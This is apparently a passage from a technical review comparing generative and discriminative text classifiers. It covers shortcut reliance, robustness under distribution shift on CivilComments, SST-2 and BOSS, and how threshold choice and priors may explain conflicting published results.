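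Xue and Titterington also thought the comparison unfair, because naive Bayes assumes independent features and logistic regression does not. They found the two-stage pattern on all eight datasets with continuous features when LDA assumed independence, and on six of them when it did not. Without that assumption, LDA beat logistic regression on small training sets and roughly matched it on large ones. LDA's higher final error therefore seems to come from assuming independence rather than from modelling the data in general.

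Their simulations support this. LDA was at least as good as logistic regression at every training size when the data fitted LDA's assumptions. When the data badly violated those assumptions, logistic regression was generally better, and the simulations showed no convincing sign that LDA learned faster. They conclude that the choice between the two depends on whether one is more confident in a model of p(x, y) or of p(y|x).

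Ng and Jordan assumed that logistic regression directly minimises the number of errors, which it does not. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that the same difference in learning speed holds for the loss that logistic regression does minimise, and for more than two labels. They then trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on frozen features from pre-trained image models. Naive Bayes approached its final accuracy faster in every setting, but logistic regression later overtook it only when the features came from models pre-trained on labelled images.

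None of these results carries over directly to a generative language model. The model predicts each word from all the words before it, so it doesn't make naive Bayes' independence assumption and need not share naive Bayes' higher final error. But it also doesn't estimate each frequency separately, so the proof that naive Bayes learns quickly doesn't apply. The theory also covers only error on new data from the same source as the training data, and a classifier can do well on such data by using a shortcut.

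### Whether modelling the whole text prevents shortcuts

Once a classifier has learned a shortcut that works, the gradient that would teach it other features shrinks, which is called gradient starvation. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that generative classifiers avoid this because they have to model the whole text. Suppose most reviews that mention a film's budget are negative. Learning this helps the model predict "budget" after the negative label, but it doesn't help predict "superb" after "The acting is", so the gradient for learning about "superb" stays as strong as before. In their experiment on CivilComments, the generative classifier's gradient did not shrink during training.

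The model then weights the two kinds of evidence. Li, Kumar and Pathak suspect that it gives most weight to the features that agree with the label most consistently. These should be the core features, meaning those that still predict the label after a shift.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, start from the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion. A shortcut is part of the text, so a generative classifier has to model it, whereas a discriminative one can ignore any feature it doesn't need. If "budget" is nine times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, it adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the lead of the negative label. The review in the worked example had a lead of 1.1 for positive, so adding the word "budget" would give it a lead of 1.1 for negative and a 0.25 probability of being positive. On a site where "budget" mostly appears in positive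 reviews, the classifier would make this mistake often. Adjusting the prior would not solve the problem, because p(x|y) has changed.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both kinds of classifier would learn the same p(y|x) for the training source, so they would rely equally on the shortcut, to the extent that it helps predict y in that source. Any difference between them must come from limited data, the training process, or limits on what the model can represent. Both groups looked for such differences in artificial data, where they knew which feature was the shortcut.

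### The Gaussian toy problem

In the version that Li, Kumar and Pathak use, the label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature equals y plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut has a fixed size, and its sign matches the label in 90% of examples.
- The noise features are random numbers unrelated to the label.

The minority group consists of examples in which the shortcut has the wrong sign. Accuracy on this group shows how much a classifier relies on the shortcut.

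#### LDA and logistic regression

Li, Kumar and Pathak first set σ to 0.15, which makes the core feature almost perfectly reliable, and added 1,024 noise features. LDA and logistic regression had similar ID accuracy, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority group. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples.

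This fits the earlier explanation based on margins. With so many features, logistic regression can get a wide margin by using the shortcut for most examples and memorising the exceptions with the noise features.

They then varied the size of the shortcut and the amount of noise, using 32 training examples each time. LDA had higher ID and OOD accuracy when the noise features were large, because logistic regression overfitted to them. Logistic regression did better on both measures when the noise features were small. In between, logistic regression had higher ID accuracy and LDA had higher OOD accuracy, while the reverse was extremely rare.

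When they raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution. They attribute this to its preference for consistent features, and the formula for LDA bears them out. When features are independent given the label, as they are here, the weight of each one is

weight = (mean for positive − mean for negative) / variance within a label

Quadrupling σ multiplies the core feature's variance by 16, so its weight falls to a sixteenth. The shortcut's weight stays the same.

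That explains why LDA relies more on the shortcut, but not why it does worse than logistic regression, which also has reason to use the shortcut once the core feature is noisy. A calculation for σ = 0.6 and unlimited training data helps to explain this:

| Classifier | ID accuracy | Minority-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Logistic regression | 97.5% | 84.3% |
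| LDA | 96.2% | 63.1% |

Both classifiers gain ID accuracy from the shortcut and lose minority-group accuracy, but LDA gives it more weight than even the ID data justify. The shortcut has two values and is right nine times out of ten, so it is worth odds of 9 to 1. LDA assumes that every feature follows a bell curve, which raises those odds to about 85 to 1. A generative classifier that treated the shortcut as a two-valued feature would match logistic regression exactly. So, at least with plenty of data, LDA does worse because it assumes the wrong distribution, not because it is generative, much as Xue and Titterington would have predicted.

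#### Two networks of similar size

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues object to comparing LDA with logistic regression at all. LDA has an exact solution and makes assumptions that suit Gaussian data, while logistic regression has to search for its solution step by step and may end up with a poor one when examples are few. The result could therefore reflect how the two methods find their weights. (The shortcut in the toy problem isn't Gaussian, so LDA's assumptions suit the data less well than this objection implies.)

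Kasa, Raavi and colleagues instead compared two small neural networks. The discriminative one is an ordinary multilayer network with 17,410 parameters. The generative one is a MADE, which predicts each feature from the label and the features before it, and has 18,440 parameters. They gave both networks two hidden layers of 128 units and trained them with the same optimiser, learning rate and stopping rule. The data resembled the earlier toy problem, except that the shortcut also had some Gaussian noise. For the OOD test, they removed the shortcut.

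The discriminative network did better on average and on the worst group, with small, medium and large training sets. It learned a nearly straight boundary based on the core feature, while the generative network learned a curved one that favoured the majority group. Making the core feature more reliable helped the discriminative network but hardly affected the generative one, the opposite of how LDA behaved. Two small Transformers, one discriminative and one generative, ranked the same way.

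These results show that a generative classifier can be less robust than a discriminative one of similar size. They are weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, that modelling everything leads to reliance on shortcuts. As the number of noise features grew, the generative network's performance fell almost to random guessing. A classifier that relied entirely on the shortcut would still be right on 90% of ID examples, so near-random accuracy on such examples would point to a badly fitted model of the data. The two networks are also less similar in size than they look, because MADE's parameter count includes connections that its design switches off to stop each feature from depending on later ones.

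MADE may share LDA's problem. It predicts a single bell curve for each feature, but within each label the shortcut has two peaks, a large one where it matches the label and a small one where it doesn't. One bell curve can't represent both, so the network probably overrates the shortcut however much data it has. This fits the finding by Kasa, Raavi and colleagues that more data did not solve the problem. A language model doesn't have this limitation, because it gives every word in its vocabulary a separate probability. If "budget" is nine times as common after the negative label, the model can learn that ratio, so it need not overrate the shortcut as LDA does.

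## Experiments with generative classifiers on text

Generative text classifiers tend to do better than discriminative ones when labelled examples are scarce, and worse when they are plentiful. Studies agree less about which kind relies more on shortcuts. Two research groups tested both kinds on CivilComments and reached opposite conclusions, possibly in part because their classifiers differed in how readily they labelled comments toxic.

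### Early experiments with recurrent networks

*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) compared generative and discriminative LSTMs on six datasets of news, reviews, questions and encyclopaedia articles. When trained on all the data, the discriminative LSTM beat the better of two generative versions on every dataset, by 1.4 to 6.9 points. With 5 to 1,000 examples per label, the generative LSTM usually did better on every dataset except AG News, a news dataset. Ng and Jordan had found the same pattern with naive Bayes and logistic regression.

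Yogatama and colleagues also report that generative LSTMs cope better with distribution shift, but the shift they tested was the arrival of new labels. In one experiment, the models learned the labels one at a time and could not return to earlier examples. The discriminative LSTM learned to give the newest label to almost everything, and reached only 40.5% accuracy on AG News, which has four labels. A generative LSTM reached 90.2%, because it can learn what sports articles look like without changing what it has learned about business articles. This advantage is useful when categories change, but the experiment doesn't show how well either model would handle text from a new source with the same labels.

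Later work made generative classifiers more accurate. *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (Ding and Gimpel) added latent variables, which are unobserved categories that help explain the text. *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2020) then introduced GenNLI, which scores the hypothesis given the premise and each possible label. GenNLI is trained for 20 epochs to predict hypotheses, then for another 15 to score them higher under the correct label than under the wrong ones, so it isn't purely generative.

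The table gives accuracy on MNLI in per cent.

| Training examples per label | GenNLI | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| 100 | 49.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| 500 | 60.6 | 63.6 | 68.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 74.6 |
| all | 67.5 | 83.3 | 87.3 |

With five examples per label, BERT and RoBERTa did no better than guessing. With up to 100 examples per label, GenNLI beat both of them and XLNet on four of five datasets, even though only its word vectors were pre-trained.

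The results with unbalanced labels are less favourable. Ding and colleagues removed 50% to 90% of the examples of one label in 21 settings, and RoBERTa was the most accurate model in 20 of them.

Ding and colleagues also flipped some training labels at random in two datasets with two labels each. On RTE, RoBERTa was still ahead with 30% of the labels flipped, but with 50% flipped GenNLI led by 58.8% to 52.0%. They count this as evidence of robustness, but no model could learn the task from that data, because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information in them. RTE has no public test labels, and the reported scores come from the same 277 pairs that they used to choose GenNLI's settings. Picking the best of several settings on so few pairs could easily produce 58.8% by chance.

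Most of GenNLI's main tests used text from the same source as the training data, except MNLI, whose test pairs came from genres absent from its training data. The MNLI scores above therefore include a mild domain shift, but without scores on the training genres, they don't show how much accuracy each model lost to it. In a footnote, Ding and colleagues mention training on MNLI and testing on SICK to see whether GenNLI's ability to copy words from the premise would help with new data. They found no consistent trend.

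### Opposite results on CivilComments

Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all their CivilComments classifiers from scratch, so differences in pre-training could not affect the comparison. The discriminative classifiers were encoders with 67 million parameters, and the generative one was a left-to-right model with 42 million. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
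|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 87.9 | 49.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 89.2 | 55.6 |
| Balanced labels | 90.1 | 58.1 |
| Generative | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice use a first network to find examples to emphasize when training a second. Balancing the labels, which means training the network on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, improved worst-group accuracy by more than half as much as the generative classifier did. It lowered ID accuracy by only half a point, while the generative classifier lowered it by nearly eleven points.

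Because the encoder and the left-to-right model have different architectures, Li, Kumar and Pathak also trained one left-to-right design in three ways:

| What the network learned to predict | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label after the text | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| The text, then the label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| The text after the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Learning to predict the text made no difference when the label came after the text. They therefore reject the explanation that generative classifiers are more robust because modelling text gives them better features in general.

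Their preferred explanation is that the discriminative model's training signal fades, while the generative model's doesn't. They measured the gradient on a minority group, toxic comments about Black people, and on majority examples. In the discriminative model, the gradient started high for the minority group but eventually decayed, as it did for the majority. In the generative model, it was similar for both groups and rose slightly.

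This measurement can't show how much the generative model was still learning about toxicity. Li, Kumar and Pathak note that a generative model can always make a given text more probable, so its gradient never reaches zero. Much of that gradient may come from learning ordinary grammar and vocabulary. The model that predicts the text and then the label should have a persistent gradient for the same reason, yet its worst-group accuracy was only 35.4%.

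Kasa, Raavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models of three sizes from scratch and fine-tuned pre-trained BERT and GPT-2. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with a head | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
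| GPT-2, label last (pseudo-generative) | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Masked label (pseudo-generative) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

The generative GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size. Among the pseudo-generative models, those with 30 or 120 million parameters beat BERT, but the pre-trained GPT-2 with the label last did slightly worse than BERT.

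Pre-training does not explain the disagreement between the two groups. The generative models that Kasa, Raavi and colleagues trained from scratch with 30 and 120 million parameters had worst-group accuracies of 27.1% and 36.7%. The 42-million-parameter model of Li, Kumar and Pathak reached 61.4%, but its overall accuracy was about ten points lower than that of the other two models.

### How a threshold could produce both results

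About 88.6% of the test comments are harmless, so a classifier that always answers "harmless" is 88.6% accurate overall and 0% accurate on every toxic group. Two of the small models in the table above have exactly these scores. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues also report a weighted F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores according to how common each label is, of 0.833 for both models. Such a classifier would have about the same weighted F1 (0.94 × 0.886 = 0.833).

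The paper describes the small generative model's score on the hardest demographic group as complete failure. But a model that gives every comment the same answer isn't using the text, so it isn't relying on a shortcut.

The generative classifier of Li, Kumar and Pathak seems to have erred in the other direction, labeling too many harmless comments toxic. Its accuracy was 79.8%, nearly nine points lower than if it had labeled every comment harmless. Only 11.4% of the comments were toxic, so even if it missed all of them, it must also have mislabeled at least one harmless comment in ten to have an error rate of 20.2%. If it caught three quarters of the toxic comments, it mislabeled roughly one harmless comment in five.

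(The 79.8% is almost certainly plain accuracy, although they selected their models by class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments. If the ID accuracies in their table were class-balanced, the 91.4% for the label-last model would require it to catch at least 83% of toxic comments. That would be hard to reconcile with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%.)

A missing prior is a likely reason for the false alarms. The paper describes the text classifier without one, but doesn't make clear whether the published scores also leave it out. Without a prior, a generative classifier labels a comment toxic whenever the text is more probable given the toxic label than given the harmless one. Because toxic comments are rare, this amounts to labeling a comment toxic whenever the real probability that it is toxic exceeds 11.4%, whereas a discriminative classifier normally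 uses a threshold of 50%.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one classifier scores every comment, and the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless comments and 2 for toxic ones. The hardest group of toxic comments averages 1.7, and the hardest group of harmless comments averages 0.6. The rows differ only in the threshold.

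| The classifier answers "toxic" | Overall accuracy | Hardest toxic group | Hardest harmless group | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 88.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| above 50% probability | 92.3 | 37.3 | 92.3 | 37.3 |
| above 26% | 90.6 | 57.9 | 81.6 | 57.9 |
| above 11.4% | 84.1 | 75.8 | 65.5 | 65.5 |

The second row is close to the published scores of the label-last model (91.4% and 35.7%), the third row is close to those from training with balanced labels (90.1% and 58.1%), and the last row has the same pattern as the generative classifier. So changing the threshold could raise worst-group accuracy by more than 25 points even if the classifier had learned nothing new about toxicity. This explanation is an inference from the published scores, and neither research group tested it.

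The rules for choosing models could increase the difference. Class-balanced accuracy gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight, so a classifier that always answers "harmless" scores only 50% and would rarely be selected. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues selected models by weighted F1, on which the same classifier scores 0.833 and a good one about 0.92. Selecting by weighted F1 does little to favor models that catch more toxic comments but raise more false alarms.

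The two groups may also have used different priors. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues say that they assume equal priors, but their formula adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens, including the label token. If their code did the same, the scores included the label frequencies from the training data, which favored "harmless" by log(0.886 / 0.114), or about 2.05. A small model that had learned little about toxicity would then always answer "harmless". It might do so even with equal priors, because only about one training text in nine had the toxic label, and the model may have learned to predict words less well after that label.

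Li, Kumar and Pathak partly answer the threshold explanation. They plotted many training runs and found that generative classifiers had higher worst-group accuracy than discriminative classifiers with the same ID accuracy. But each point on the plot depends on the classifier's threshold as well as its features, so the plot can't separate their effects. Their image results are less open to this objection. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the generative classifier's accuracy was 96.8% in distribution and 79.4% on the worst group, compared with 88.8% and 32.2% for standard training.

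#### What a threshold doesn't explain

BERT beat the generative GPT-2 on both overall and worst-group accuracy at every size. A difference in threshold alone would normally improve one measure at the expense of the other, so GPT-2 was probably a weaker classifier in general. The pre-trained GPT-2 was slightly less accurate than always answering "harmless". These results are good evidence that a generative classifier can be a bad choice, but weaker evidence that it relies more on shortcuts than a discriminative one.

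BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pre-training, as Kasa, Raavi and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing GPT-2 with the label first to GPT-2 with the label last avoids these differences. The label-last version was better on both measures at all four sizes. Its worst-group accuracy was 7.8 points higher for the pre-trained models and 17.3 points higher for the largest models trained from scratch.

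Li, Kumar and Pathak tested the same label-last form and got a worst-group accuracy of 35.4% at an overall accuracy of 91.7%, while the 120-million-parameter model of Kasa, Raavi and colleagues reached 54.0% at 92.1%. The models differ in size and training details, and the second group used only one random seed. This gap of nearly 19 points between two versions of one method, at almost the same overall accuracy, makes it hard to interpret either the generative classifier's 8-point lead over standard training in one study or its 12-point deficit to pre-trained BERT in the other.

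Researchers could test the threshold explanation without training new models. They would save each model's scores for the test comments, try every threshold, and compare worst-group accuracies at the same overall accuracy. To find out how much of the remaining difference is due to chance, they would need to repeat the training with several seeds.

### Sentiment tied to writing style

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues also built a shortcut into SST-2, where positive and negative reviews are about equally common. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite reviews in two styles, young people's internet slang ("lowkey intense") and imitation Shakespeare ("A tale most daring"). Positive training reviews were mostly in slang and negative ones mostly in imitation Shakespeare, but at test time the style was random. The four groups were the combinations of style and sentiment.

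When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training reviews, the generative GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was near zero and BERT's was about 27%. GPT-2 also did worse than BERT at every weaker correlation tested, and the gap widened as the correlation grew. The pattern held across model sizes and amounts of training data.

They report that both models had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but this can't be their accuracy on reviews with random styles. If each group made up a quarter of the test data and GPT-2 got one of them almost entirely wrong, its overall accuracy could not be much above 75%. They probably measured the 90% on reviews that kept the training correlation. A classifier that used only style would score exactly 90% on those reviews and 0% on the worst group, so GPT-2 may have learned little besides style.

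The experiment by Kasa, Raavi and colleagues shows that GPT-2 used the style of the reviews, but not whether the cause was the generative decision rule or difficulty with the text. They argue that GPT-2 can't simply be bad at understanding Shakespearean English, because it would then do equally badly on positive and negative reviews in that style. But a classifier that couldn't understand these reviews could still learn that they are usually negative, and it would then get almost all the negative ones right and almost all the positive ones wrong.

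The choice of shortcut may also have particularly disadvantaged the generative model. Style affects nearly every word in a review. A perfect language model would recognise the style after a few words, and the style of later words would add no further evidence about the label. A less accurate model might count the style again with each new word, much as naive Bayes counts "special effects" twice, once for each word. Nobody has tested this, but one way to do so would be to compare the results with those for a shortcut confined to one word, such as "budget".

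These results are still stronger evidence against generative classifiers than the CivilComments results, because the labels are balanced and the choice of prior matters much less. But the shortcut is unusually strong and artificial, and Kasa, Raavi and colleagues warn that the effect would probably be smaller with weaker correlations.

### Training size, model size and noisy text

In their earlier study, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues compared five kinds of classifier on nine datasets, including film reviews, news and tweets. They trained Transformers with 1, 6 and 12 layers from scratch on seven training set sizes, from 128 examples to the full dataset, with three random seeds each.

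With one layer, every model performed close to chance when data was scarce, and only the encoder improved much with more data. With twelve layers, the generative left-to-right model and the diffusion model beat the encoder on small training sets, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. On the full datasets, the best twelve-layer model was the pseudo-generative one that fills in a masked label. The old finding that generative classifiers do better with little data held for large Transformers but not for very small ones.

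Putting the label first generally worked better with few training examples, and putting it last worked better with many. The label-first model also had better calibrated probabilities on seven of the nine datasets when data was scarce. The encoder's probabilities were well calibrated at all training sizes.

To test robustness to altered text, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues deleted random tokens or replaced them with other random tokens. The table gives the percentage of tokens they had to alter before a model lost 10% of its best weighted F1, averaged over the datasets. A higher number means a more robust model.

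| Model | Deleted, 6 layers | Deleted, 12 layers | Replaced, 6 layers | Replaced, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 47.8 | 51.1 | 37.8 | 32.2 |
| Left-to-right, label first | 46.7 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
| Left-to-right, label last | 51.1 | 46.7 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| Masked label | 46.7 | 34.4 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Diffusion | 53.3 | 54.4 | 34.4 | 35.6 |

(The published paper gives 54.5 for the twelve-layer diffusion model, and the preprint gives 54.4. The averages all fit nine datasets tested in steps of ten percentage points, which makes 54.4 the correct rounding.)

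If they did use such steps, diffusion's lead over the twelve-layer encoder on deleted words is one extra step on three of the nine datasets. The encoder's lead over the generative left-to-right model is better supported because it totals twelve steps, but it almost disappears with six layers.

The ranking also depends on the size of the score loss being compared. With twelve layers, more words had to be replaced to reduce the generative left-to-right model's score by 20% or 30% than to reduce the encoder's by the same percentage. Such large losses are harder to interpret, because a model can keep much of its score by always choosing the most common label. On the hate-speech dataset, where 77% of the test tweets have the same label, always choosing that label gives a weighted F1 of about 0.66.

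The diffusion model's robustness probably comes from its training, since it classifies by filling in a masked label instead of scoring the text. During training, it restores texts that are missing anywhere from a few words to all of them. The masked-label model also trains on incomplete texts, but with only 15% of the tokens hidden, and it was the least robust twelve-layer model when words were deleted. The largest diffusion model was slow, taking 24.8 seconds for a batch of 1,024 texts, compared with 1.3 seconds for the encoder and 2.1 for the generative left-to-right model.

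None of these tests used text from a new source, and Kasa, Gupta and colleagues say their findings may not apply under distribution shift. As with the tests by Neerudu and colleagues, a model can also score well on this measure because its accuracy on clean text was low.

### Pre-trained models with few examples

The published version of the study includes an experiment with pre-trained models that the preprint lacks. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base as a discriminative classifier and the smallest GPT-2 as a generative one. On most datasets, BERT was better at every training size, so the generative advantage with few examples disappeared. They suggest that pre-training acts like a very large amount of extra data, which would remove the main benefit of generative classifiers. They also point out that BERT and GPT-2 differ in their pre-training data and objectives, so BERT's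 better results may not be due to the decision rule.

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, avoided that problem by using the same model, GPT-2-large, as both a discriminative and a generative classifier. In the direct method, which is discriminative, the model reads a review and scores the continuations "It was great" and "It was terrible". In the channel method, which is generative, it scores the review as a continuation of each of those sentences. They treated all labels as equally probable. In their main prompting experiments, they left GPT-2's weights unchanged and gave it at most 16 labelled examples.

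Across eleven datasets, the best channel method was 3.1 points more accurate on average than the best direct method, and 7.2 points more accurate in the worst case. The worst case is the combination of label wording and training examples that gave the lowest accuracy, not the group of texts that did. The table gives average accuracy on SST-2, with the worst case in brackets. The direct scores include a correction for GPT-2's general preference for some label wordings.

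| Examples in the prompt | Direct | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 (76.9) | 77.1 (74.8) |
| All 16 together | 66.8 (51.7) | 85.0 (83.1) |
| One at a time, with the results combined | 79.7 (68.0) | 77.5 (59.5) |

On SST-2, the channel method did much better than the direct method only when all the examples were in one prompt. In that format, adding examples helped the channel method but made the direct method much worse than using none.

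Min and colleagues also trained a few added prompt vectors while keeping the rest of GPT-2 fixed. They recommend the channel version of this method when training examples are few, their labels are unbalanced, or the classifier must handle labels absent from the training data. These findings are compatible with BERT outperforming GPT-2, because GPT-2 could classify better generatively than directly and still do worse than a fine-tuned BERT.

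## Large language models that classify from a prompt

In-context learning does not change a model's weights, so it does not fit a model such as GPT-4o to SST-2 the way fine-tuning fits BERT. The large models in this section predict the label from the text, as in the direct method of Min and colleagues, so their decision rule is discriminative.

### What counts as a shift

Even without a training set, the test text can differ from the examples in the prompt, as when the examples are film reviews and the test text is a phone review. It can also differ from the model's pre-training data. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) considers a third case, in which the whole task is unlike those the model learned from.

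A mismatch between the test data and the examples in the prompt is easy to create and measure, but a mismatch with the pre-training data is much harder to establish because developers seldom disclose that data. A phone review is new to a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, but GPT-4o may have been trained on that very review and its star rating. Such contamination can make a model look robust when its accuracy comes partly from memorized data. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the only confirmed shift for large models is one over time, using test data released after the pre-training data was collected.

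Some researchers simply assume that their test data is new to the model. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, do so openly when they test Llama 2 and Mixtral on medical cases and on product reviews from Flipkart. Others look for indirect evidence:

- *Prompt Optimization with EASE?* (2024) introduces tasks meant to be unfamiliar and reports 17.6% average accuracy on them with randomly chosen examples, against 64.7% on a standard collection. Low accuracy may only mean that the tasks are hard, however.
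- *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, as a sign of unfamiliarity. But Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found that perplexity hardly registered shifts that other measures detected clearly.
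- *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowers scores significantly but mostly preserves the ranking of models. The drop could come from memorised questions or from sensitivity to wording.
- *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) recommends contrast sets, in which small edits change the correct label. A model that remembers the original label will get the edited version wrong.

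Even without contamination, it is often unclear which texts a benchmark is supposed to represent. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) gave different weights to the questions in existing benchmarks. This changed scores by up to 10% and moved models by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the test texts the same and changing only the examples in the prompt. Anything the model has memorized about those texts is then available in both conditions.

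### Examples from another topic

Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) used this design in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*. One task was to tell apart two genres, such as news and reviews, and the other was to recognise text written by Claude 3 Sonnet. They used ten test texts on each of 25 topics, such as sport. The five examples in the prompt were either on the same topic as the test text or clearly on other topics. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

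| Task | Model | Same-topic examples | Off-topic examples | Off-topic examples, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Genre | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| Genre | GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 63.2 |
| AI-written text | GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 85.2 |
| AI-written text | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 82.0 |
| AI-written text | GPT-3.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 66.0 |

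GPT-4o lost 21.6 points on genre and 17.6 on AI-written text. Each score comes from 250 texts and has a margin of error of up to about six points, so losses this large are not due to chance.

The cause is probably that the model uses subject as a shortcut. If the news examples are about politics and the reviews are about music, the model may classify by subject. If all the examples are about sport, subject doesn't distinguish news from reviews, so the model has to rely on style and purpose.

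Roussinov and colleagues designed the detailed prompt to prevent this. For genre, they told the model to consider features such as tone, sentence structure and purpose, and for both tasks they told it not to use topic. With this prompt, GPT-4o recovered 7.2 of the 21.6 points it had lost on genre. On AI-written text, it gained 20 points and did better than it had with same-topic examples. But the researchers didn't try the detailed prompt with same-topic examples, so some of the gain may be a general improvement unrelated to the shift.

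GPT-4o's advantage over a small fine-tuned model also depended on the prompt. Roussinov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five off-topic examples, and it scored 64.4% on genre and 62.0% on AI-written text. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o scored only three to four points higher. With the detailed prompt, it scored 12 points higher on genre and 23 points higher on AI-written text.

These losses may be larger than a typical user would see, because the prompts deliberately left out descriptions of the labels and the model had to infer their meaning from five examples. Large language models can already interpret labels such as "positive" and "negative". In BOSS, GPT-3.5 averaged 72.5% on the three OOD sentiment datasets when its examples were Amazon reviews, and 73.6% when they came from each dataset's own training data. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) did better with the Amazon examples, averaging 73.7%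 compared with 71.6%.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models on BOSS

BOSS also compares prompted models with T5 models fine-tuned on all the ID training data. The prompted models in the table were given examples from the ID dataset, and the OOD columns show averages over three datasets per task. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Sentiment, ID | Sentiment, OOD | Toxicity, ID | Toxicity, OOD | Inference, ID | Inference, OOD |
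|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 57.5 | 88.6 | 59.6 | 89.4 | 45.5 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 58.7 | 86.3 | 64.8 | 90.6 | 51.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, prompted | 84.3 | 52.3 | 89.7 | 47.8 | 39.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 84.6 | 73.7 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 87.8 | 72.5 | 60.2 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 49.5 |

Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for in-distribution data and prompting a large model for out-of-distribution data. Their results support this for sentiment analysis, where GPT-3 beat both T5 models by about 15 points out of distribution. For natural language inference, GPT-3 was only 1.3 points ahead of the fine-tuned T5-3B, and GPT-3.5 was behind it. LLaMA-7B did worse than T5-large on all three tasks.

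The choice of test data favours the prompted models, because Yuan and colleagues selected for datasets on which a fine-tuned T5 did badly. GPT-3.5's entire lead on sentiment comes from DynaSent and SemEval, the two datasets on which T5-large did worst. On SST, the two models are tied at about 75%.

Label frequencies also distort the comparison. Without fine-tuning, T5-3B scored 84.6% on the Amazon reviews and 33.6% on DynaSent, about what it would get by answering "positive" every time. If a constant answer does score that well, GPT-3's 84.6% on Amazon is no better, and its small drop out of distribution comes partly from a change in label frequencies.

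The toxicity results have the same problem. LLaMA-7B scored 89.7% on the ID comments and 20.2% on AdvCivil, the comments altered to fool a classifier. T0-3B, a version of T5 trained on many tasks written as instructions, scored 10.6% and 80.9%. On each dataset, the two models' scores add up to about 100%, so LLaMA-7B probably labelled almost every comment harmless and T0-3B almost every comment toxic. If so, about nine in ten ID comments are harmless and four in five AdvCivil comments are toxic. GPT-3.5's rise from 60.2% on ID comments to 80.6% on AdvCivil could therefore come from labelling too many comments toxic.

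### Fine-tuning and prompting at equal size

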